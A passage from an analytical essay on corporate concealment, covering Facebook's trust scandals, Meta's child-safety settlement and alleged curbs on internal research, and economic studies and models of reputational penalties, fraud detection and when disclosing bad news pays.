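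In a 2017 Ponemon Institute survey, 79% of Facebook users thought the company was committed to protecting their personal information. A few weeks after the Cambridge Analytica news, 28% thought so. This drop is much larger than any in the experiments on disclosure, although people asked about privacy during a privacy scandal tend to give extreme answers.

In a Pew Research Center survey in mid-2018, 42% of American Facebook users said they had taken a break from the platform of several weeks or more in the past year, and 26% said they had deleted the app from their phone. But Pew found that 68% of American adults used Facebook in January 2018 and 69% did in early 2019, so most of these users must have come back, or others replaced them. The company's published results also show that use held up on a larger scale.

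| Year | Average daily Facebook users in December | Revenue for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.40 billion | $40.7 billion |
| 2018 | 1.52 billion | $55.8 billion |
| 2020 | 1.84 billion | $86.0 billion |
| 2021 | 1.93 billion | $117.9 billion |
| 2022 | 2.00 billion | $116.6 billion |

The worldwide totals make the company's position look a little better than it was. In the United States and Canada, where the scandal got the most attention, daily users stayed at about 185 million throughout 2018, and nearly all the growth came from elsewhere. But growth in those two countries had stopped before the news broke.

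Investors worried more than users did, but only briefly. Facebook's shares fell about 18% in the seven trading days after the first reports and had regained the loss by mid-May. In July 2018 they fell 19% in one day, after the company forecast slower growth and higher costs. Some of those costs were for privacy and security, so the scandal may have contributed. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, imposed a $5 billion penalty, about 9% of the previous year's revenue, for privacy violations from that period.

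The effect of Haugen's leak on trust is harder to measure because opinion of Facebook was already poor. In a CNN poll in November 2021, about three-quarters of American adults said Facebook was making society worse. A single poll taken after the leak cannot show how many thought so before.

Teenagers kept using Instagram. Pew found that 62% of American teenagers used it in 2022 and 61% in 2024. Facebook's share price hardly moved on the day of the *Journal*'s story, but by 4 October it had fallen about 13%, while the Nasdaq index had fallen about 6%. If the shares normally moved in line with the index, the abnormal return was very roughly −7%. This figure overstates the effect of the leak, because the last day's fall coincided with a six-hour failure of all the company's services.

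A much larger fall came in February 2022, when Meta lost 26% of its value in a day. It had just reported the first quarterly drop in Facebook's daily users, only about a million out of 1.93 billion, and warned that Apple's new iPhone privacy settings would cost it about $10 billion that year. Apple's settings and competition from TikTok are more likely causes of the fall than Haugen's documents. Meta's revenue reached $201 billion in 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Meta’s $17 billion child-safety settlement is the biggest tech payout ever*).

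### Why people stay with a company they distrust

A social network is more useful when more of your friends are on it, which economists call a network effect. Someone who leaves alone loses touch with everyone who stays. In a 2023 experiment, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much money they would need to give up Instagram for four weeks. They wanted $47 on average if everyone else stayed, but would have paid about $10 to have all the students at their university, themselves included, leave it. Many people were apparently using Instagram even though they would have preferred that it not exist.

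Facebook's researchers heard something similar from teenagers. According to Wells and colleagues, a research manager told coworkers that teenagers disliked how much time they spent on Instagram but felt they had to be present. Many wanted to use it less but lacked the self-control. Habit and the fear of missing out both kept them using it, and neither depends on trusting the company.

Leaving a platform is also a weaker protest when the alternatives belong to the same owner. Someone who left Facebook for Instagram or WhatsApp in 2018 was still using a Facebook product. TikTok has since become a competitor for entertainment, but it doesn't replace the family photographs and contacts that people have accumulated on Facebook over a decade.

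When people can act on their distrust with almost no effort, many do. In 2021 Apple began to require apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Refusing took one tap, and most Americans who saw the question refused. They were refusing apps in general rather than Meta in particular, but their refusals did more visible damage to Meta's revenue than either scandal had.

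Most people who distrust Meta are not its paying customers. About 98% of its revenue in 2018 came from advertisers, who care whether people use the platform and buy things. In July 2020, more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook to protest its handling of hate speech. Revenue that quarter was still 22% higher than a year earlier, because millions of small advertisers did not take part.

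Distrust can limit a company in ways that user numbers don't show. Soon after the leak, Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. Jason Sattizahn, who researched user safety at Meta until 2024, says in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025) that the company also ruled out using biometric data, such as facial layout, to detect underage users of its virtual reality headsets. He says one reason was that Meta knew the public did not trust it with such data. If he is right, distrust made the headsets less safe for children.

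### The trials and the settlement

The largest cost of the leak so far is Meta's $17 billion settlement with states, reached nearly five years later. A group of state attorneys general opened an investigation after the *Journal*'s stories, according to Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The investigation led to a federal lawsuit in 2023 that accused Meta of designing its apps to addict children, hiding this from the public, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent.

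Juries had already decided two other cases. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully broken state law by concealing what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms, and imposed $375 million in penalties. A judge added $567 million in August. On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted as a child (date from The Star's *Meta settles first US case over school costs*, 2026). Lichtenberg reports that the jurors thought both companies had known their products could harm minors and had failed to warn users. They assigned 70% of the liability to Meta, which said it would appeal. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending.

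The states' federal trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August. California's lawyer told the court that Meta's business model was to hook users, hold them, harvest their data and hide the truth. Meta settled eight days later, before Zuckerberg had testified. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

News reports differ on the size of the Meta settlement and the number of states in it, mostly because they count different things. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists 51 attorneys general, who represent 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Only 29 of the states were part of the federal lawsuit. News From The States names Florida, New Mexico and Texas as the states outside the settlement. The states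 value the settlement at up to $17.1 billion over ten years. Meta values it at $18 billion, which apparently includes a separate award to Texas.

Meta must pay about $12.7 billion of its $18 billion penalty unconditionally. It will pay the other $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar protections for teenagers and together pay a matching sum. The guaranteed part averages $1.27 billion a year, about 2% of Meta's 2025 profit of $60.5 billion. Meta can therefore easily afford the penalty, which Lichtenberg calls the largest ever in a single technology case.

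The terms may matter more than the money. Teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and will be blocked from both between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta may not make deceptive statements about its safety features, and an independent auditor will check its compliance. Meta denied wrongdoing.

Haugen's copies of internal documents led to the investigation. Once states had sued, they could obtain many more documents through discovery, the process in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. New Mexico's attorney general argued that Meta would have corrected its misleading claims that its platforms were safe if it had disclosed the harms it had identified. A company that estimates the damage from a leak should therefore include the other documents that a lawsuit could force it to hand over.

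The settlement covers concealment, the design of the apps and the data on young children, so it doesn't show how much Meta paid for concealment alone. It also doesn't show what a jury would have decided.

### Whether leaks teach companies to study less

On 15 September 2021, the day after the *Journal*'s story, Zuckerberg emailed senior executives that he was considering whether to change how the company researched social issues. New Mexico obtained the email in discovery, and a court unsealed it in February 2026. According to Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a repost of a Verge article, he wrote that Apple did not seem to study such issues at all and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". He also thought Facebook drew more criticism because it reported more child sexual abuse material, which made the problem look worse on its platforms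 than on others.

His complaint has some merit. A company that looks for harm will find more of it than a company that doesn't, and if the findings leak, the public may conclude that the diligent company is more dangerous. But Facebook's trouble in 2021 came partly from the gap between its findings and its public statements, which it could have closed by publishing the findings.

Some executives wanted to continue the research. Javier Olivan replied that trying to understand these issues was "the responsible thing to do", but suggested concentrating on areas with a clear link to the company's products. Guy Rosen drew up options. The most extreme was to disband the teams that studied sensitive topics and outsource the work when needed. The executives chose to centralise the teams, which would give them more control over who could see the research.

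Former employees say that the controls then became much tighter. Whistleblower Aid (2025), which represents six current and former Meta researchers, reports that they sent a disclosure to Congress and two federal agencies in September 2025, alleging that the company had deleted or doctored research on harm to children. Two of the researchers testified to a Senate subcommittee.

In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn says Meta introduced the new rules in the months after Haugen's disclosures. He says that lawyers reviewed research plans, data and reports, and that the company removed questions about psychological harm from his surveys because the answers were too risky to know. He also says it told him to erase evidence that adults had propositioned children through its headsets in Germany. In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), Savage says she could not report what percentage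 of children suffered such harm in virtual reality because Meta would not let her measure it. Researchers were told that the restrictions were meant to protect them by keeping them out of future leaks.

According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Meta called the allegations a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative" and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since early 2022. It also said privacy law required it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Sattizahn replied that his team had interviewed a mother who gave consent, and had recorded nothing that could identify her child. He accepted that research had continued, and said he and his fellow whistleblowers had done much of it, but he objected that lawyers had shaped the studies to avoid damaging results.

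If he is right, the number of studies proves little. A letter from Senator Blackburn's office quotes guidance that survey questions must not lead teenagers to discuss "things like dieting or body image concerns", the subject of the most damaging slides in Haugen's leak. A company could run hundreds of surveys under such a rule without learning whether the problem had got worse.

Courts disagree about what some of the evidence shows. In October 2025, the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* examined four documents in which Meta researchers described legal advice. The judge wrote that lawyers had told them to "remove", "block" and "limit" research. She found probable cause that the advice had furthered a crime, fraud or other misconduct, but did not decide whether it had. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of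 the Chamber of Commerce* (2026), which supports Meta, points out that two California courts examined the same documents in January 2026 and reached the opposite conclusion. The federal court found no evidence that Meta had destroyed anything, since the versions from before and after the advice still existed. In July, the D.C. Court of Appeals declined to overturn the October order because it contained no clear and indisputable error (U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026)), which falls short of ruling that the order was correct.

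The second California court held that lawyers' advice on the direction of future research stays confidential as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. So if lawyers persuade a company to stop studying a danger, the public may never find out why. Companies are more tempted to avoid such research when verdicts depend on what they knew.

The leak probably made Meta more cautious about what it studied and wrote down. The email shows that executives reconsidered research because of the leak, and the researchers gave consistent accounts of what happened next. But lawsuits may have influenced Meta as much as the fear of leaks did. The four documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, after the litigation over teenagers had begun, and the lawyers said they were concerned that investigators could use the research.

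There is much less evidence that other companies drew the same lesson. Zuckerberg believed that several competitors already studied harm less than Facebook did. If he was right, the leak was not what led them to limit their research. Snap, which owns Snapchat, began publishing an annual index of young people's well-being online in 2022, the year after Haugen's disclosures.

The settlement may partly offset the effect at Meta. It sets up an independent foundation to study teenagers' well-being, and Meta must give the foundation data from users who consent. Outside researchers can then ask about body image even if Meta's lawyers would prefer to avoid the subject.

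## How large and how lasting the penalties are

Each year, the guaranteed part of Meta's settlement will cost it about 2% of its 2025 profit. Figures like this and the legal records both support the common complaint that companies caught hiding something pay very little. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 cases between 1978 and 2002 in which US federal authorities took action over a company's false accounts. Regulators fined only 47 of the companies, and half of those fines were below $0.9 million. Investors sued more often, but fines and settlements together averaged only $23.5 million per company.

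These sums leave out what a company loses when others no longer trust it. Customers may buy less, suppliers may demand stricter terms and lenders may charge more interest. Economists call the total value of such losses the reputational penalty.

### How to calculate a reputational penalty

Nobody can observe a reputational penalty directly. Researchers instead take the abnormal fall in a company's market value and subtract the other costs of the scandal:

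reputational penalty = abnormal loss in value − fines − settlements − cost of correction

Suppose the heater company was worth $1 billion before the newspaper published its managers' emails, and the news caused an abnormal return of −20%. Its shareholders lost $200 million. If the company then pays a $20 million fine, $40 million to settle lawsuits and $60 million to repair the heaters, the remaining $80 million is its reputational penalty.

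When a company has published false accounts, the cost of correction is the amount by which they had inflated its share price. Karpoff and colleagues give the example of a company with $100 of assets, which investors value at 1.5 times its assets, or $150. If managers overstate the assets by $10, investors will value the company at $165. Once the truth comes out, its value falls by $15 even if nobody thinks worse of the managers, so the researchers subtract that $15 from the total loss.

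This method's weakness is that it attributes every unmeasured cost to reputation, including lawyers' fees and the time managers spend on the investigation. It also assumes that investors correctly predicted the fines. If the heater company's investors had expected a fine of $100 million instead of $20 million, that mistake would explain the whole $80 million.

Iacobucci (2014) points out in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions* that legal and reputational penalties also affect each other. A company that cheats despite the risk of a huge fine may look worse than one that risks only a small fine. Subtracting legal penalties from a company's total loss can therefore show how much of a past loss was reputational, but not how much the company would have lost under a different fine.

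### False accounts

A 1993 study by Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott found that companies lost an average of $60.8 million in share value after news of fraud. According to the University of Washington, legal costs explained only 5.5% of the fall. Karpoff, Lee and Martin improved on this method by also subtracting the part of the loss that corrected inflated share prices. They had enough data to do this for 384 of their companies, which lost 38% of their value on average. The table breaks down the combined loss.

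| Part of the loss | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | $5.0 billion | 3.3% |
| Settlements with investors | $8.6 billion | 5.6% |
| Correction of inflated share prices | $37.4 billion | 24.5% |
| Reputational penalty | $101.5 billion | 66.6% |
| Total | $152.5 billion | 100% |

The reputational penalty was about 7.5 times the fines and settlements. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, plus $0.36 in fines and settlements and $2.71 from damage to its reputation. Unmeasured costs are unlikely to explain the gap. Even if the companies had spent as much on lawyers as they paid in fines and settlements, the reputational penalty would still be about 6.5 times the fines and settlements.

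A few very large companies account for most of these totals. The average loss was $397 million, but half of the companies lost less than $22 million. By this calculation, 78 of the 384 companies suffered no reputational penalty. Companies with research programmes or heavy debts tended to lose more, perhaps because they depend more on promises that a contract cannot fully spell out, or on lenders' confidence.

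Share prices did not fall less when companies disclosed their own accounting irregularities. On the day the first news came out, these companies' shares fell by an average of 26%, compared with 22% in a mixed group of cases that included whistleblowers' charges and investigations by other agencies. But the companies that disclosed may have had worse problems, and the sample leaves out any that avoided federal action by confessing.

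### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

American cases often take years, and each new announcement mixes news about the offence with news about the likely penalty. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided this problem by studying Britain, where regulators at the time kept most investigations secret until they had finished, then announced the offence, the fine and any compensation in a single statement. British investors also rarely sued, so the announcement revealed the full legal cost.

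The researchers began with 341 announcements from 2001 to 2011 and kept 40 that concerned listed companies, stated the full payment, and had not leaked or coincided with other important news. In 26 cases the company had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage products or announcing bad news late. In the other 14 it had harmed outsiders, for example by neglecting rules against money laundering. The table gives averages as a percentage of the company's market value.

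| Who was harmed | Change in share price | Fines and compensation | Change due to reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | −2.62% | 0.31% | −2.31% |
| Outsiders | +0.24% | 0.19% | +0.43% |
| All 40 cases | −1.68% | 0.27% | −1.41% |

Armour and colleagues describe the average reputational penalty as nearly nine times the fine, but it is only about five times the fine and compensation combined. Among companies that had harmed customers or investors, it was about 7.5 times the combined payment, the same ratio as for false accounts in the United States. This close match is partly luck, because the margin of error around the 2.31% loss is about 2.4 percentage points.

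Companies that had harmed outsiders suffered no detectable reputational penalty, but with only 14 cases, an average loss of up to about 1.8% remains possible.

Studies of pollution provide better evidence on outsiders because they cover more cases. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but by an amount similar to their legal penalties. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the paper covers 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Shares fell by 1.69% on average when the press first reported an allegation.

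For the 148 violations with data on penalties, legal costs averaged 2.26% of the company's value, while its share value fell by an average of only 0.62%. The fall was probably smaller than the costs because investors had already expected some of them, rather than because polluting improved the companies' reputations. When the researchers left out cases that the press first reported at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

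Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with more recent data and again found no significant reputational penalty. Share prices fell less than in the earlier analysis, and legal penalties had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' value. The complaint that companies pay little therefore has more support in the case of pollution.

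### Why the victim matters

The usual explanation is that people change how they deal with a company when they fear it will harm them too. Customers who learn that their bank sold others unsuitable mortgages have reason to go elsewhere. If a steelmaker poisons a river, its customers may disapprove, but the steel is still good and they can keep buying it without risk to themselves.

If this is right, courts and regulators have to supply most of the deterrence when the victims are outsiders. Armour and colleagues argue in a VoxEU column that fines should be much larger in such cases. In their sample, fines were only slightly larger, at 0.19% of company value compared with 0.13% for harm to customers or investors.

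The explanation also suggests that customers and investors might punish an AI developer less for hiding the danger of a catastrophe than for overstating what its product can do, because the catastrophe could harm millions of people who had never paid the developer for anything. They would probably react more strongly if they thought the danger threatened them too, or that governments would shut the product down.

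But these studies do not separate the effect of who was harmed from the effect of dishonesty. Companies that falsify accounts or mislead customers have lied, whereas many polluters have had an accident or neglected a rule. Half of the British cases of harm to outsiders were failures to report transactions properly, which may look more like carelessness than deceit. People judge dishonesty more harshly than incompetence, which may explain part of the difference in penalties.

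Volkswagen's pollution harmed outsiders, but the company had also deceived its customers, so the 33% fall in its shares fits either explanation.

The fall in the credit bureau Equifax's share price is harder to explain with the theory. In September 2017 Equifax announced that hackers had stolen data on more than 140 million people, a breach it had known about for nearly six weeks. Most of those people were not its customers, since Equifax earns much of its money by selling credit records to lenders. Yet the company lost about a third of its market value, or roughly $6 billion, within six trading days. In 2019 it agreed to pay up to $700 million to settle with regulators and consumers. Investors may have feared that the penalties would be much larger, that new laws would follow, or that lenders would stop trusting Equifax with data.

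There are also exceptions in the other direction, such as the 78 companies that misled investors without a measurable reputational penalty. Armour and colleagues also cite a large 2017 study of corporate lawsuits that found smaller reputational losses than earlier work, perhaps because it included less serious cases. Who was harmed is therefore a useful guide to the likely penalty, but a company could not rely on it to predict its own.

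### How long the losses last

A share price should fall at once by the value of the future losses that investors expect. It can then stay low even if customers gradually return, because investors had already allowed for their return. It can also rise again for unrelated reasons. Equifax's shares regained their old price after about two years, but its shareholders had still done worse than the wider market, which rose by nearly a fifth in that time.

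In the British cases of harm to customers or investors, share prices did not recover within ten trading days. In the American cases, an average of more than four years passed between the first and last announcements. Shares fell by an average of 14% when a company announced that it was under investigation, and by about 10% when regulators first made their case public. Karpoff and colleagues also cite research on other kinds of misconduct, which found that companies later had lower earnings and paid more to raise money.

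Of the 384 companies in the main analysis, 190 had no chance to recover because they failed or left the stock exchange before their case ended. Some had probably falsified their accounts because they were already failing, so the scandals cannot explain all of these exits. But the reputational share of the loss was slightly higher among the 194 survivors, at 73%, so failing companies do not explain the main result.

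Consumers' opinions may recover at a different speed from share prices. In *When do product crises hurt business?* (2022), Yang, Freling and colleagues combined 30 years of research on how product crises affect consumers' opinions and found that the damage depended on the crisis, the product and the consumers. In *Research provides insight on how companies should respond to negative publicity* (2022), Traci Freling says bad publicity is likely to have a lasting effect when the threat is severe and the product is health-related or directly involved in the crisis.

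Her example is Abbott Laboratories' baby formula. She says the company knew in October 2021 that its factory might have a problem, but failed to prepare for the publicity around the later recall and shutdown. The shutdown contributed to a national shortage, so parents who distrusted Abbott may have had nothing else to buy.

The reason for a crisis may matter as well as its severity. Toronto Metropolitan University's *When brands break trust* describes a review of 74 studies on brands that people think have violated ethical norms. It argues that these brands have a far harder time recovering than brands whose products have failed, because an ethical violation makes people doubt a brand's values, while a product failure makes them doubt its competence. This agrees with the experiments on dishonesty and incompetence, although many studies of brands also rely on invented scenarios.

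### What happens to executives

Shareholders bear most of a company's losses, but its managers decide what to conceal, so their own risk also affects the decision. The authorities named 2,381 individuals in the 585 American cases and brought criminal charges against 558. In a companion study, Karpoff and colleagues found that 93% of the managers whom the authorities held responsible had lost their jobs by the end of the case.

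The evidence on directors is less clear. Two studies found little sign that directors suffered when investors sued their company for fraud, but a third found that outside directors lost seats on other companies' boards.

Such penalties should discourage managers from starting to conceal something. But a manager who has already started and expects to be fired when the truth comes out has a strong reason to keep hiding it, even when shareholders would be better off with an early confession.

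### Fraud that nobody discovers

All these figures describe companies that were caught. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied how reported frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a larger part than investors, auditors or the main financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. People were more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to inside information or could earn a reward.

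Estimating how many frauds stay hidden is harder. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) did so using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large American companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, new auditors, journalists and investors examined its former clients more closely than usual. The researchers counted only frauds that had begun before then, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them.

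Suppose 100 in every 1,000 companies are committing fraud, whether or not Andersen had audited them. Close scrutiny exposes 90 of the 100 among former Andersen clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposes 30 of the 100 among other companies. The researchers see only the 30 and the 90, and estimate the ordinary chance of detection as

30 / 90 ≈ 0.33

The true chance of detection in this example is 0.30. The estimate is slightly too high because even close scrutiny missed some frauds, so Dyck and colleagues treat it as an upper limit. They put the real figure at 0.33, with a plausible range from 0.24 to 0.45. Dividing the share of companies with detected fraud by 0.33 implies that about 10% of large public companies commit fraud in an average year.

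This method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they cheated more often, or if suspicion led to more unfounded accusations against them, ordinary detection would be better than the estimate implies. Dyck and colleagues cite earlier studies that found Andersen's clients had not needed to correct their accounts unusually often. The estimate also depends on how fraud is defined, ranging from 0.29 for frauds that auditors detected to 0.52 for cases the Securities and Exchange Commission pursued. Most of these are allegations that companies settled before a court ruled on whether anyone intended to deceive.

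Combining this chance of detection with the penalties for false accounts gives a rough idea of whether the penalties are large enough to deter fraud. Suppose a company that is never caught keeps each dollar of inflated value, while one that is caught loses the dollar and another $3.08 in legal and reputational penalties. If p is the chance of detection, cheating breaks even when

(1 − p) × $1.00 = p × $3.08

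which gives p ≈ 0.25. With only the $0.36 in legal penalties, the break-even chance would be about 0.74. At the estimated detection rate of one in three, cheating would therefore pay on average if companies faced only legal penalties, but not once they also lost their reputation.

The margin is small, because the probability of detection could plausibly be as low as 0.24 and the penalty estimates come from cases serious enough for federal action. Managers can also sell their shares before anyone discovers the fraud. Where a company's victims are outsiders, the reputational penalty may be close to zero, so legal penalties have to provide nearly all of the deterrence.

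## When a company gains by disclosing

A company that finds a fault in its product before anyone else does has to choose between a certain loss now and a possible, larger loss later. Let D be everything it loses by disclosing now, including trust, sales and legal costs. L is everything it loses if it stays silent and someone else exposes the fault, and the revelation probability, p, is the chance that this happens. The discount, d, is the weight the company gives to a later loss compared with an equal loss today, from 0 (none) to 1 (the same weight). If a secret that never comes out costs nothing, the company does better to disclose when

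D < d × p × L

Suppose the heater company would lose $10 million by announcing the thermostat fault and $14 million if a newspaper exposed it. If the company counts later losses in full, disclosure pays only when the chance of exposure is above 10/14, about 0.71. If the company plans to assure customers that the heaters are safe, and exposure of that lie would cost it $40 million, disclosure pays when the chance is above 0.25. But if exposure of the lie is years away and the company counts later losses at half their value, the chance must be above 0.50.

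| Alternative to disclosing now | D | L | d | Disclosure pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 10 | 14 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Silence, with exposure far off | 10 | 14 | 0.5 | never |
| False reassurance | 10 | 40 | 1 | 0.25 |
| False reassurance, with exposure far off | 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Keeping up an earlier false reassurance | 30 | 40 | 1 | 0.75 |

The serious harm a company suffers when a lie is exposed gives it a reason not to lie, but not necessarily a reason to disclose, because it can also say nothing. It loses that option when a customer or regulator asks about the thermostat directly, since openly refusing to answer looks suspicious.

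The last row is for a company that has already lied. Confessing would now reveal the lie as well as the fault, so I have raised D to 30 for illustration. The chance of exposure must then reach 75% before the company gains by confessing. One false reassurance can therefore lead a company to give many more.

The condition also leaves out harm to the people who keep using the heaters. A company may profit more by staying silent even when disclosure would prevent fires that cost far more than $10 million.

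### What the experiments can measure

Most experiments on stealing thunder in effect set p at 1, because every participant learns the bad news. Without a discount, the condition then becomes D < L, which the results mostly support. The experiments don't measure p, so anyone who concludes from them that companies should always disclose is assuming that every secret comes out.

They also can't give the ratio of D to L, but Kotowski's experiment can, because one group never heard the news. In the one scenario with clear results, confession lowered credibility by 0.60 to 0.88 points compared with a secret that stayed hidden, and exposure lowered it by 1.22. Dividing the first loss by the second gives a break-even chance of exposure between 0.49 and 0.72. If companies' secrets come out about as often as Dyck and colleagues estimated for fraud, roughly one time in three, silence would have preserved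 more credibility on average.

That is a rough figure from a weak test, and it measures credibility rather than money. In the dating study that Kotowski described, by contrast, disclosure did better than silence, so D was negative and disclosing was the better choice whatever the chance of exposure. A company that has to recall its heaters can't expect the same result.

### How soon a secret comes out

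A secret can come out in any year, which a single probability of exposure does not capture. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, model a company whose bad news may become public at any moment. The expected cost of hiding it at each moment is the rate at which such news becomes public multiplied by the penalty for having hidden it.

Their arrival rate offers a way to combine p and d. If μ is the yearly rate of exposure and r is the yearly rate at which the company discounts the future, then for a company that plans to stay silent indefinitely,

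d × p = μ / (μ + r)

With a discount rate of 10% a year, the heater company should disclose rather than stay silent only if the exposure rate is above 25% a year. If it would otherwise tell a lie that would cost $40 million when exposed, it should disclose at any exposure rate above about 3.3% a year. But a chief executive who will retire in three years may count only exposure before then. At an exposure rate of 10% a year, the chance of that is about 26%, although the secret would almost certainly come out eventually.

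The rate depends partly on what people gain by talking. Marinovic and Varas point to the US False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and, if the Justice Department joins the case, keep 15% to 25% of the money recovered. They also describe the case of GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug Avandia. In 2007 a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* linked the drug to heart attacks, and prescriptions and the company's share price fell sharply. Four employees told the government that the company had concealed two earlier internal studies, and in 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to plead guilty and pay $3 billion in a settlement that covered the withheld information.

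So the danger and its concealment can become public years apart and through different people. A company that estimates p only from the chance that outsiders will find the danger may leave out the chance that its own staff will prove the company knew.

Marinovic and Varas conclude that some chance of concealment remains in this model however large the penalty is. Larger rewards for informers can't eliminate it either. If every company disclosed its bad news, a whistle-blower would gain nothing from a costly investigation and would stop looking, which would make concealment safe again.

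### What people infer from silence

Silence can hurt a company even if no one exposes what it is hiding. Customers who know that a company has tested its heaters may wonder why it never published the results. In some conditions, that suspicion alone should force the company to disclose. Economists call this argument unravelling.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses boxes of apples to show why sellers disclose quality. A box holds up to 100 apples, the seller knows how many, and buyers know that the seller knows. The seller may leave the box unlabelled but may not lie on the label. Suppose all numbers are equally likely and buyers at first assume that an unlabelled box is average, with 50 apples. Every seller with more than 50 will then label the box. The remaining unlabelled boxes average only 25, so sellers with more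 than 25 label theirs too, and so on. In the end, buyers assume that an unlabelled box is empty.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misreport them. If buyers can detect that he is withholding something, they should respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume the worst, so he does best to tell them everything.

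This changes the disclosure condition. If suspicion costs a silent company S straight away, and exposure would later raise its total loss to L, disclosure pays when

D < S + d × p × (L − S)

If suspicion costs the heater company $4 million when it stays silent, disclosure pays once the chance of exposure exceeds 0.60, rather than 0.71. If suspicion costs as much as disclosure would, the company gains nothing by staying silent, even when exposure is impossible.

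The argument holds only under the strong assumptions that disclosure is free, that buyers can check what the seller discloses, and that they reason carefully about what silence means. Grossman notes that a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is too vague for buyers to check.

He also suggests that a full warranty can substitute for disclosure when buyers can't verify quality but can see whether the product breaks, and that buyers should be suspicious of anything less. The heater company could promise to pay for any fire damage its heaters cause. But a warranty depends on the company's ability to pay, so it is little use against harm large enough to bankrupt the company.

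### When the company may know nothing

Unravelling also fails if buyers aren't sure that the seller knows anything. A company that has never tested its thermostat has no results to publish, and it can't easily prove that it has none. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the company's future earnings. One answer in this line of research is that a company with bad news can pass for one with no news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, show that managers disclose only some information when investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or knows nothing.

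Suppose half the apple sellers know how many apples are in their boxes and half don't. Of 100 boxes, about 50 belong to sellers who don't know, and these average 50 apples. If the sellers who do know stay silent whenever they have fewer than 41, about 21 more boxes are unlabelled, and these average about 21 apples. The unlabelled boxes together then average 41, so buyers will pay for 41 apples, and a seller with fewer has no reason to label the box.

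| Chance that a seller knows the number | Sellers who know stay silent below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 41 apples |
| 90% | 24 apples |
| 99% | 9 apples |
| 100% | 0 apples |

The more certain buyers are that a seller knows about a problem, the harder it is for the seller to benefit from silence. A rule requiring the heater company to test its thermostats and announce that it had done so would therefore put pressure on it to publish the results, even if the rule didn't require publication. Without such a rule, a company has a reason to look ignorant. According to Kwon's abstract, it may later reveal that it wasn't. If investors learn bad news from elsewhere and managers then quickly produce information showing things are not as bad as feared, the managers must have had that information already.

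### Why higher damages can backfire

One might expect larger damages to force more disclosure. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, finds that they can do the opposite. In his model, an investigator catches a seller who withheld information with probability q, and the seller must pay the buyer β times the amount the buyer overpaid. The seller gains the overpayment by staying silent and expects to lose q × β times as much, so withholding bad news pays whenever

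q × β < 1

The same disclosure condition applies here, with the overpayment as D and the damages as L. If investigators catch one seller in three, damages must be more than three times the overpayment to deter sellers from withholding information. Dye notes that investors who sue over withheld information typically recover far less than they overpaid.

Below that level, higher damages make silence more attractive to sellers, because buyers who know they may be compensated will pay more for a product whose seller discloses nothing. In the apple market where half the sellers know the number, expected damages of half the overpayment raise the threshold for disclosing from 41 apples to about 45. The effect is small, and it depends on buyers pricing in their chance of compensation. Few people do that when they buy a heater, though it is more plausible that professional investors do.

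Penalties for hiding bad news can also make investors find silence reassuring instead of suspicious. Marinovic and Varas point out that when investors expect companies to reveal bad news promptly for fear of lawsuits, they take silence as a good sign and the share price rises. Companies with bad news can get the same rise by staying silent, which tempts some of them to hide it.

### People who trust silence too much

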